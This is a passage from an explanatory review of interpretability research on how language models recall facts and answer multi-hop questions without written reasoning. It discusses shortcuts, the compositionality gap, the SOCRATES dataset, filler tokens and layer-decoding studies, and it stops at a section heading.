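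Where an alternative path ends also depends on the test. When the researchers gave skipped layers Merkel's most recent vector instead of the one for Gates, the main paths barely changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93. The researchers suggest that conflicting information about another person forces the model to compute the attribute earlier. Two paths count as alternatives if they differ at all, so they may share some layers.

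Hochman and colleagues offer their findings as an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If a fact needs several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, wherever the knowledge is. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by editing weights. It also doesn't easily explain why edits worked in GPT-J's late layers, where the subject's vector may already be complete. However, when they replaced the subject's vector *after* the end of the main path, this destroyed the right answer more than 99% of the time in both models. Later layers still read that vector, so a late edit could override a fact without changing the place that supplied it, as Hase and colleagues had proposed.

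### Why redundancy is not an ensemble

Either of the two routes to "German" gives the right answer alone, unlike the four mechanisms in the invented Colosseum example, which are right only in combination. The second route makes the answer more reliable but doesn't supply evidence that the first lacks.

Removing a component often doesn't distinguish these cases. If the mixed heads are removed from that example, "Italy" still beats "Spain" by 7 to 6, even though the other three mechanisms each score a wrong answer above "Italy". A small loss after ablation could mean that a full backup exists or that the remaining heuristics together still favor the right answer. A better test is to keep one route and disable the others, as *isolate* does for the layers that process a name. A redundant route should still succeed, while a heuristic should fail on inputs where its rule gives the wrong answer.

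Self-repair makes ablation still harder to interpret. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened in factual recall, among other tasks, and even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token. Other researchers have found backup heads that do the same job as a model's main heads but become active only when the main heads are disrupted. When other components compensate for an ablated one, the drop in performance understates what that component normally contributes.

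Hochman and colleagues searched for a path separately for each prompt, so their paths do not settle whether the routes are heuristics. A route that guessed a person's language from the surname would pass the test for Angela Merkel, because "Merkel" is a German surname, but would fail for a Merkel who grew up speaking English. To rule out such a heuristic, researchers could take the path found for one person and try it on many others, including people with misleading names.

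Redundant routes are also compatible with the four additive mechanisms, which mostly concern how the last position turns the available information into an answer. Several routes could each build an adequate vector for the subject, and an ensemble of heads could then read it.

### Different models rely on different parts

*Isolate* keeps or skips whole layers, so it can't separate the effects of attention and the MLP within a layer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 17 models, using 100 facts that the models completed correctly. Causal tracing gave the familiar result for GPT and most Llama models, with the largest effects in early MLP layers at the subject's last token. In Qwen2.5 models, and in versions of them further trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, early attention layers also had large effects.

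A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers restored the subject's vector but held one module at its noisy value, then measured how much of the recovery disappeared. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the most important attention layers removed only 8% of the effect, while holding the most important MLP layers removed 84%, so by this measure the MLP layers mattered most in this model too. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

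In one experiment, researchers set the attention or MLP output of five neighbouring layers to zero at the subject's last token, then counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention caused a large drop in this count in most Qwen models, whereas in GPT and most Llama models the large drop came from zeroing early MLP layers. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B, which depended on early attention, and one DeepSeek version of Qwen, which gave inconsistent results.

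The contrast between the model families remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, which suggests that early attention does more than assemble the parts of a name, such as "Angela" and "Merkel". Differences in MLP size, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary did not explain the contrast. This is fair evidence that recall in Qwen2.5 depends heavily on early attention, but weaker evidence that attention weights *store* the facts, as the researchers sometimes say. A layer can also be necessary because it prepares a vector that another layer uses to look up the fact.

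### How short an account can be

For a typical fact in Llama 3.1 8B, the first five or six layers build up the subject's vector, and later layers use it to produce the answer. This summary is still accurate for a normal run, when the backup routes are unused. But because those routes exist, disabling the usual route might not remove the fact, and the layers on that route might not be the best ones to edit. To show that a model no longer stores where Angela Merkel comes from, researchers would have to rule out the other routes as well.

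The account is also short only because it doesn't explain what happens inside each layer. In the one case where the Google DeepMind team looked inside, they identified the five layers that linked athletes to sports, but found no compact rule that could replace the list of names.

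## Multi-hop questions with the shortcuts removed

A two-hop question asks about something that it describes but does not name. One example is "In Scarlett Johansson's birth year, the Summer Olympics took place in the country of". Someone who knows that Johansson was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games can combine these facts to answer "the United States". The unstated middle answer, 1984, is called the bridge entity. A language model that names the right country without writing any steps may also have used 1984 as an intermediate step, which would be latent reasoning.

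But the model may not have needed the year. The additive mechanisms that Chughtai and colleagues found for single facts could produce the same answer. Johansson is American, so her name makes "United States" more likely, and the words "the country of" make country names more likely. "United States" fits both cues and happens to be right. The same method would fail for Macaulay Culkin, another American actor, who was born in 1980, when the Games were in Moscow. A model that combined the two facts would answer "the Soviet Union".

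### Answering from part of the question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) say that a model may be using a shortcut whenever it can answer correctly from only part of the question. In a subject-object shortcut, the model links the named entity to the answer because the two often appear together in its training text, as "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" do. Part of a name can be enough, as when "Washington" in "University of Washington" suggests the American national anthem. In a relation-object shortcut, the wording of the relation suggests a common answer regardless of the subject. For example, "the country of" might lead to "United States".

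*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, distinguishes factual shortcuts, which link a question directly to its answer, from shortcuts based on surface patterns. For example, models often treat arithmetic operations as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. Such a model would handle 7 + 2 but could confuse 7 − 2 with 2 − 7. Both kinds of shortcut are heuristics in the sense used so far.

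### The compositionality gap

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 models on two-hop questions and found the opposite problem. The models often failed even when they knew both facts. The paper defines the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 120 of the two-hop versions correctly, its gap is 40%. Counting only questions where the model knows both facts separates a failure to combine facts from ignorance of them.

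The gap persists in later models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, including naming the capital of the country where a park lies and giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. Nearly all of the drop came below 70 billion weights.

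A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because answers reached by shortcuts also shrink the gap. Press and colleagues' questions about celebrities were especially vulnerable to shortcuts. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer, and found at least one for 85% of the 8,693 questions. The share is still 82% without the four categories that have numerical answers, such as the rounded latitude of a country, which could appear on a page about a celebrity by coincidence. These results do not prove that models used the shortcut.

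### Old answers that survive an edit

Researchers can look for a shortcut by changing one of the facts and checking whether the final answer changes with it. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a model answers that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and researchers edit the host to France. The model's answer for the host continent should change from Asia to Europe. If the model directly links "next Olympic Games" to "Asia", it may still answer "Asia".

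The researchers tested GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,000 chains of two to four facts, using three editing methods, including ROME. After each edit, they asked the single-hop questions and three versions of the multi-hop question. In 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and method, the model's single-hop answers reflected every new fact, but it still gave the old final answer to at least one version of the multi-hop question. These cases tended to involve subjects and answers that often appear together in Wikipedia.

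Some of the counts behind that comparison look unreliable. Ju and colleagues report 25,834 co-occurrences of "Fanta" and "Atlanta". That seems far too many for a soft drink, and the count may include words such as "fantasy". They also compared the neurons that mattered for a multi-hop question with those that mattered for its single-hop parts. The overlap was 3.4% for pairs that rarely or never appear together and 2.9% for the others. The difference fits the shortcut hypothesis but is tiny.

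A model may also give an old answer after an edit because it has several routes to the same fact, as Hochman and colleagues' results suggest. The edit might change the route that the single-hop question uses but miss the one that the multi-hop question uses. The model would then still combine two facts, one of them out of date. To test their own shortcut explanation, Ju and colleagues set to zero the neurons that mattered most for the multi-hop question, in cases where subject and answer appeared together more than ten times. For Llama 2 edited with ROME, the share of cases with an outdated answer fell from 32% to 25%, but the share with a correct answer rose only from 17.7% to 19.2%. Erasing the supposed shortcut removed some old answers but did little to make the model combine the new facts.

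### A dataset built to block shortcuts

Yang and colleagues tried to keep shortcuts out of the questions from the start. Their dataset, SOCRATES, joins pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, that share a bridge entity. They left out questions whose answer also fits the subject in some simpler way. This rule would exclude the Johansson question, because the United States is also her country of birth. They also asked two small commercial models to guess a university's or person's country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either guessed correctly.

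The main filter searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removed any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document under any of their known names. This left about 32,000 of roughly 100,000 candidates. The researchers then reduced the number of questions about years and removed faulty questions, which left 7,232 covering 17 combinations of relations.

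Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and scored each by its latent composability. This is the share of two-hop questions that the model answers correctly without writing the bridge first, counting only those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. It equals 100% minus the compositionality gap (a gap of 40% would be a composability of 60%), except that they first remove two kinds of correct answer.

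The evaluation removes an answer as guessable if the model also gives it when the question no longer identifies the subject. One model was asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born. It correctly answered "Albert Einstein", who received the prize for 1921, but it gave the same answer when the prompt asked only who won "in the year", without naming a year or a person. The evaluation also removes an answer if the model writes the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two steps, before the final answer. When asked for the Nobel laureate from the year Lagos State University opened, one model wrote "1983" and then the correct name.

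The first of these rules probably makes the scores slightly too low. A model could combine the facts about Balke properly and still have Einstein as its default guess. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions, gets 30 of the two-hop versions right, and could have guessed 10 of those. Removing those 10 lowers its score from 30% to 22% (20 out of 90), even if it never guessed.

The two best models, both from 2024, did very well on one type of bridge and badly on another.

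| Bridge | Questions | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Year | 6,975 | Chemistry laureate in a person's birth year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Country | 166 | Anthem of the country where a university is | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| University | 58 | Founder of the university a person attended | too few | too few |
| City | 33 | Year when a person's birth city hosted Eurovision | too few | too few |
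| **All** | **7,232** | | **8.4%** | **7.6%** |

The overall scores are therefore weak evidence about latent reasoning in general. Questions about years make up 96% of the dataset, mostly because the document filter removed so many of the others. On a dataset made mainly of country questions, the same models would have appeared to combine facts reliably.

The country result could still reflect shortcuts that the filter missed, since most companies keep their training data secret and the public collections only approximate it. Yang and colleagues checked this by also removing country questions whose subject and answer appeared together in Google's search results. Composability fell by only 3% of its original value, averaged over the five models with enough questions left. For OLMo 7B, an open model, they could search the actual training data. They found 110 cases where the model learned both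 facts and the subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence. The model answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it did so only after learning both facts. This order would be expected if the model combined the facts, but 13 cases is a small sample.

Without the filters, average composability was about three times as high on nearly the same mix of question types. Shortcuts are the obvious explanation, but fame may also contribute, because the filters are more likely to remove people who appear in many documents. Models may have learned facts about famous people better and be able to combine them more easily.

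### Size helps less than writing the bridge down

Larger models did only slightly better on SOCRATES. On questions whose parts both models knew, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Writing out the steps helped much more, raising GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8% and mostly removing the large difference between countries and years.

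In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed despite written reasoning, it had written the wrong bridge. Telling it to work out the birth year silently did not help, and it scored 6.1%. Yang and colleagues suspect that writing the year down makes the difference. Once "1984" is in the text, the model can use all its layers to look up the second fact, as if the question had named the year. If the model works out the year only in a late layer, few layers remain for the second lookup.

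This doesn't explain why countries are so much easier than years. One possibility, which Yang and colleagues call speculative, is that training text combines facts about countries more often. Experiments on small models trained from scratch give this idea some support. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found that such models could recall 97% of the single facts and still fail almost every two-hop question about people who never appeared in a combined fact in the training text.

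### Higher scores in newer models

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported much higher scores in a post on the forum LessWrong about latent reasoning over two and three facts. He used facts that models learn in ordinary training and built the questions to exclude guessing and memorised answers.

A question that links familiar facts arbitrarily can keep a model from answering through a learned association or a default guess. For example, a question could ask which element's atomic number equals Mozart's age at death. Mozart died at 35, and element 35 is bromine. A model could know both facts and still have read almost nothing that connects Mozart with bromine. "Bromine" is also a poor default guess, because there are more than 100 elements.

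Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. Both models' three-hop scores are a little below the square of their two-hop scores (0.60² = 0.36 and 0.31² ≈ 0.10). This is roughly what would happen if each link between facts succeeded about equally often, though two models are weak evidence for such a rule. The scores are not directly comparable with those on SOCRATES because the questions differ.

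Gemini's score of 34% depended on filler tokens, extra tokens that contain nothing useful for the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 4 5" and so on) raised the score from 18% to 34%. In earlier work on mathematics, Greenblatt had also found that repeating the problem improved results.

Filler gives a transformer more positions to compute at. Each extra token has its own residual stream, which can read the question and pass results to the position where the answer appears. But filler doesn't add layers, and each layer can read only what earlier layers have produced, at any position. Filler can therefore help a model run more lookups in parallel or repeat them, but it can't increase the number of steps the model can run in sequence. Repeating the question may also help because the model has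 seen the whole question by the time it processes "Mozart" again.

Brauer and colleagues tested filler on large open models in July 2026. One task asked for a letter in a name that the model first had to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh, so "h"). Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. The second step requires spelling rather than recalling a second fact, and a letter is easier to guess than an element, so these scores are weaker evidence about combining facts than Greenblatt's. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the extra positions have to process the question first. The benefit varied between models. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

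A swap experiment gave better evidence that the extra positions matter. The researchers used pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which someone died. They took the stored attention vectors for 100 dots from one question and inserted them into the other. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The vectors for the dots therefore carried information specific to the question.

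The newest model in these tests was Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. When its written reasoning was switched off, filler raised its score from 39% to 48% on questions that required adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. This task requires the model to recall both numbers at once, whereas in a two-hop question the first fact determines which second fact to look up.

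### Guesses that pass the filters

Each filter blocks only the shortcuts that its designers thought of. Suppose a model can place a person in roughly the right generation but doesn't recall, or doesn't use, the exact birth year. Asked who won the chemistry prize in the year when the Filipino musician Ryan Cayabyab was born, it might pick a laureate from the 1950s. The right answer is Linus Pauling, who won in 1954. A model that always got the decade right and chose at random among ten laureates would be right 10% of the time, which is more than the 6% to 7% that the best models scored on year questions.

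This guess would pass every test in SOCRATES. It doesn't depend on a document that mentions the person and the laureate together, and removing the person from the prompt would not reveal it, because the model infers the decade from the person's name. The year scores are therefore weak evidence that any model combined two exact facts. The country scores are much stronger evidence. A model that had learned only that a university was somewhere in Southeast Asia would have about ten possible anthems, so it could not reach 80% by choosing at random. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% would also be hard to explain as guessing if the questions have as many plausible answers as the Mozart example.

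Even a high score doesn't show how a model combined the facts. To name the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located, a model could first identify Cambodia and then look up its anthem, "Nokor Reach". Or the university's name could weakly promote many things associated with Cambodia while the word "anthem" promotes anthems, giving "Nokor Reach" the highest total without a separate second step. Khandelwal and Pavlick found correct answers both with and without a detectable intermediate step.

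Some questions could separate these two explanations, as the examples of Anna and Ben do. Natalie Portman was born in Israel but is much better known as an American actress. If asked for the national anthem of the country where she was born, a model that looks up the country first should answer "Hatikvah", while one that adds up associations with her name would be more likely to answer "The Star-Spangled Banner". SOCRATES has only 28 questions that go through a person's country of birth, too few to compare people like Portman with people who stayed where they were born.

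## What happens inside a model during a multi-hop question

The simplest explanation of how a model answers a two-hop question in its head is that it looks up two facts in order. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it would first identify the performer as John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then look up Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono. In a transformer, this sequence would run from the early layers to the late ones:

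1. In the early layers, the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry this information to the last position, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model uses it to look up the spouse and produces "Yoko Ono".

Identifying Lennon from "Imagine" and then recalling his spouse would be a short procedure that works for any two facts linked by a shared entity. A heuristic ensemble could instead produce "Yoko Ono" by adding up associations with "Imagine" and "spouse", without identifying Lennon.

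### Strengthening the bridge

Before building SOCRATES, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two lookups separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*. They tested three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on 45,595 prompts that covered 52 combinations of relations. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, whose mother was named Lula.

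For the first lookup, the researchers applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded how strongly the model favoured the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder did not sing. A model that identifies the singer should favour "Stevie" more strongly with "Superstition". At the best layer, this happened for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. An association between the song and Stevie Wonder could produce the same result, so they also kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The corresponding figures were 63% and 76%.

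For the second lookup, they nudged the vector in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie" and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for at most 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The test changes the computation, but it measures only the direction of a tiny effect, not whether the bridge has enough influence to decide the answer.

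In the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. If the two results were unrelated, about 45% would pass both (0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45), so prompts that pass the first test seem hardly more likely than others to pass the second.

Pass rates varied widely by question type, which the averages don't show. For 12 of the 52 combinations, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. Questions about the anthem of a country identified only by its president were among the most consistent, with pass rates of 66% to 82% across all models and both kinds of substitution. On SOCRATES, too, questions with a country as the bridge were much easier than the others.

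### Finding the layers for each lookup

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched six Llama and Pythia models for the layers where each entity first appears. They started with 82,020 queries and removed those a model could still answer when the prompt omitted the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

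They used Patchscopes to decode the vectors at "Imagine" and at the last position. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, on average the bridge first appeared at "Imagine" in layer 8.9 and the answer at the last position in layer 13.5. The bridge came first in all six models, by 3.6 to 9.2 layers. Blocking attention from "Imagine" to the last position, seven layers at a time, often changed the answer. Using this test together with traces of the bridge at the last position, they detected information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

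Patchscopes recovered the bridge at "Imagine" for only 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. A failure to recover the bridge doesn't necessarily mean that the model skipped it, because Patchscopes evidently misses some information that is present. It recovered the final answer from the last position for only 71% to 86% of the same questions, even though the model had just given that answer.

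The method can also produce false positives. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt, generated three continuations per layer, and counted a success if any of them named the entity. In a 32-layer model, that makes 96 attempts per vector. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of naming the entity by luck, at least one would do so 62% of the time. The true chance is surely much lower for John Lennon, but false positives may matter for common answers such as large countries.

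### Running the early layers again

On the sequential account, if a model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which takes a vector from a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer while the model reruns the prompt. For example, the vector at "Imagine" from layer 15 might replace the one in layer 5. The model can then process information about Lennon with layers it had already passed.

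For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This shows that the model often had the necessary facts and could use them if given another pass. It is weaker evidence for why the first pass failed. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs of layers, and a question counted as fixed if any pair worked. Some of these successes could be accidents, because any disturbance might change the output from the top-ranked answer to a close second. Comparing them with the effects of random disturbances of similar size would show how many were accidental.

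The layer measurements also only weakly support the idea that the bridge appeared too late. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared about three layers later in failed questions than in successful ones. In the other five models, the delay was about two layers at most, and in two of them the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failed questions. Patchscopes also decoded the right answer from the last position in 33% to 65% of the failures. In those cases, back-patching at that position may have strengthened an answer the model had already computed rather than supplied a missing second lookup.

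### Dallas, Texas and Austin

To show that a model uses the bridge, researchers have to change it and check whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. It approximates their output with 30 million features, many of which each respond to a single recognizable concept. The researchers traced how active features raised or lowered one another's activation and the scores of possible answers, and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated features that promote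 the names of capitals. Both routes raised the score of "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals instead, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

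They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is the best evidence for a two-step process in this case, because changing only the intermediate state changed the answer to the matching capital.

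The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass "Texas". The researchers say the two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. The direct connection is a heuristic that helps with this question but would favor the wrong answer if the prompt asked for Texas's largest city, Houston, by way of Dallas. The Sacramento result shows that changing the intermediate step from Texas to California can outweigh the direct connection. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

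The second lookup resembles the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues described, because "Texas" and "capital" each support "Austin". The model seems to need to identify Texas first, but then to combine several pieces of evidence within the second step. So evidence for two ordered steps doesn't rule out a heuristic ensemble.

These findings come from one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. But *On the Biology* describes parallel routes as the norm across its examples, so the direct connection is probably not specific to the Dallas prompt.

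*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) changed the bridge in 40 questions about national flags, using a model that processes both images and text. In one question, the model saw the Canadian flag and had to name the administrative division that contains the country's capital. Changing only the internal components related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Across the 40 questions, also changing the components for the capital gave better control over the answer. The country therefore influences the later steps, but some information about the original capital may survive when only the country changes.

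### Correct answers without a visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models seem to use the two-step route for some tasks and not for others. They tested 18 tasks that apply one function, f, and then another, g. In one task, f gives a film's director and g gives that person's birth year:

*Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942
x → f(x) → g(f(x))

Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, but didn't name the two functions. Naming them might have encouraged the model to work in two steps.

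The compositionality gap measured in Llama 3 models also appeared in other families. In OLMo 2 models, it fell from 74% at 1 billion weights to 49% at 32 billion. The gap was smaller in models that could write out their reasoning. It was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When prompts included an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew. Part of the original gap may therefore come from models failing to infer the task from the examples rather than failing to combine two facts.

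To see how a model reaches its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3 3B, at all the tokens of the new input and the cue for the answer. They recorded the reciprocal rank of x, f(x) and g(f(x)), which is 1 for the top-ranked token and 0.5 for the second. They call the processing compositional if f(x) rises before the final answer does, and direct if f(x) never becomes visible. They included only examples where the model got each step and the full question right, which left enough data for 12 tasks.

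In one of these tasks, antonym-spanish, the model has to give the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, as in "bogus" → "authentic" → "auténtico". The English opposite usually appeared clearly before the Spanish word. In movie-director-birthyear, the model gave the right year even though the director almost never became visible. Across tasks, the visibility of the intermediate answer was only weakly related to the model's accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none).

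Individual examples also seemed to fall into two groups. For 82% of them, the highest reciprocal rank of an intermediate answer was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The scale exaggerates this apparent choice between two mechanisms, because only ranks 3 to 10 fall in the middle. A token ranked 11th counts as very low, as does one ranked 100,000th, even though 11th place among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would be a strong trace of the intermediate answer.

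### When a simple shift gives the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that a model skips the intermediate step when the whole task is already simple in its embedding space, the space of vectors that it stores for tokens. Let E(x) be the average of the input's starting vectors and U(y) the stored output vector for the answer's first token. For each task, they looked for one fixed shift t such that

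E(x) + t ≈ U(g(f(x)))

They fitted t on 100 examples and measured how well it predicted the direction of U on the rest. The better the shift predicted this direction for a task, the less visible the intermediate answers were (r² = 0.65 across tasks). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

The correlation is substantial but rests on few tasks. With 12 independent tasks, the usual 95% interval for an r² of 0.65 would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, and these tasks aren't independent, because three of them translate antonyms. The tests on the four other models used largely the same tasks. When the researchers used a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens, r² fell to 0.30.

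A shift can also fit well just because a task's answers resemble one another. Llama 3 splits a year such as 1942 into "194" and "2", and the analysis looks only at the first token. For birth years, the shift therefore only has to map film titles to a small group of similar tokens that stand for decades. The model could guess the decade without identifying the director, since someone who made a film in 1991 was probably born between the 1930s and the 1960s. But it would rarely guess the last digit as well, so this heuristic can't easily explain a high rate of exact answers.

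The model may still have identified the director even if the logit lens doesn't show the name. Biran and colleagues found early layers where Patchscopes could decode the bridge entity (here, the director) although it wasn't among the logit lens's top tokens. A later layer could also read the director from a vector even when neither method finds the name there.

Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching to test whether the intermediate answers they did find affected the model's output. Suppose the model is given a prompt for the Spanish opposite of "bogus", and the researchers insert a vector from a prompt for the German opposite of "philosophical". If the vector encodes the English word "practical", the output should shift towards the Spanish word for "practical". On average, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 and that of the new Spanish answer rose by 0.20. The score of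 the German answer rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried some information about German. The intermediate word has a causal effect, but the patch lowered the original answer's score much more than it raised the new Spanish answer's score. Effects were smaller in two tasks about companies.

For films, a useful test would be to replace any information the vectors hold about the director with information about a different director. If the model still gave the original director's birth year, the case for a direct route would be much stronger.

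### Answers that appear before the bridge

Biran and colleagues expected questions with three or more hops to work similarly to two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with MQuAKE, a public set of questions that chain up to four facts. They used the same Patchscopes setup on questions where the model correctly answered both the full question and every single-hop part. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became decodable.

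| Model and question | Correct questions | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes decodable at an earlier layer than the final answer on average, as the sequential account predicts. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer becomes decodable before even the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. If the decoding is reliable, the model must have found a candidate answer without first representing the bridge entity in a decodable form.

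Liu and colleagues explain this by extending the account of Geva and colleagues, in which early layers recall information about a subject and later attention extracts the answer. In their recall-and-extract account, recall also happens at later tokens, where the wording read so far can bring up a likely answer directly. They compare this early signal to intuition. It can influence the final choice even though it plays no part in working out the bridges, because earlier positions can't read later ones. The probability of the right answer then comes from several routes:

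P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(link 1) × … × P(link n) + P(direct) × P(answer by the direct route) + other routes

As an invented example, suppose the model uses the chain and the direct route equally often, every link succeeds 80% of the time, and the direct route is right 30% of the time. The direct route then supplies 32% of the right answers to two-hop questions and 42% of those to four-hop questions, because a long chain breaks more often. Liu and colleagues use the formula to motivate their experiments and don't estimate each route's share.

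The evidence for the inversion is weaker than the table suggests. On average, the answer comes before the first bridge in only one of six rows. Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, and may name a common country or city by chance. Because the measurement records the earliest success, one chance match can make an answer seem to appear many layers too soon. When the researchers kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the original questions, the difference for four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. When they instead kept the most similar 10% for each question separately, the difference was 0.78.

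Results for individual questions show a clearer trend but also complicate the claim that two-hop questions have no inversion. Among Llama 3 questions where both the first bridge and the answer were decodable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. The four-hop figure comes from only 116 questions, with a 95% interval of 61% to 77%. The increase is probably real, but the 37% for two-hop questions means either that direct routes are already common there or that the measured order is often wrong.

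Being able to decode the answer early also doesn't prove that the model uses that early answer. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran each question normally, but replaced one internal output with its counterpart from a run with noise added to the subject. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early outputs lowered this probability more at the last few tokens than at the subject, especially with more hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. The early signal therefore seems to matter most in GPT-J and least in Llama 3. Of these two models, only Llama 3 shows an inversion in its four-hop averages.

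But the test could miss an early answer that the model guesses from the question's wording. If a question asks for an official language, the model might favour "English" whatever the subject is. Adding noise to the subject would leave that guess unchanged, so swapping the guess between runs would have no effect even if the model relied on it. Liu and colleagues didn't remove questions whose answers a model could guess in this way. They could check for such guesses by changing only the subject of a four-hop question, so that the right answer changes too. An early answer that stayed the same would have come from the wording alone.

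## Teaching models invented facts and testing whether they combine them

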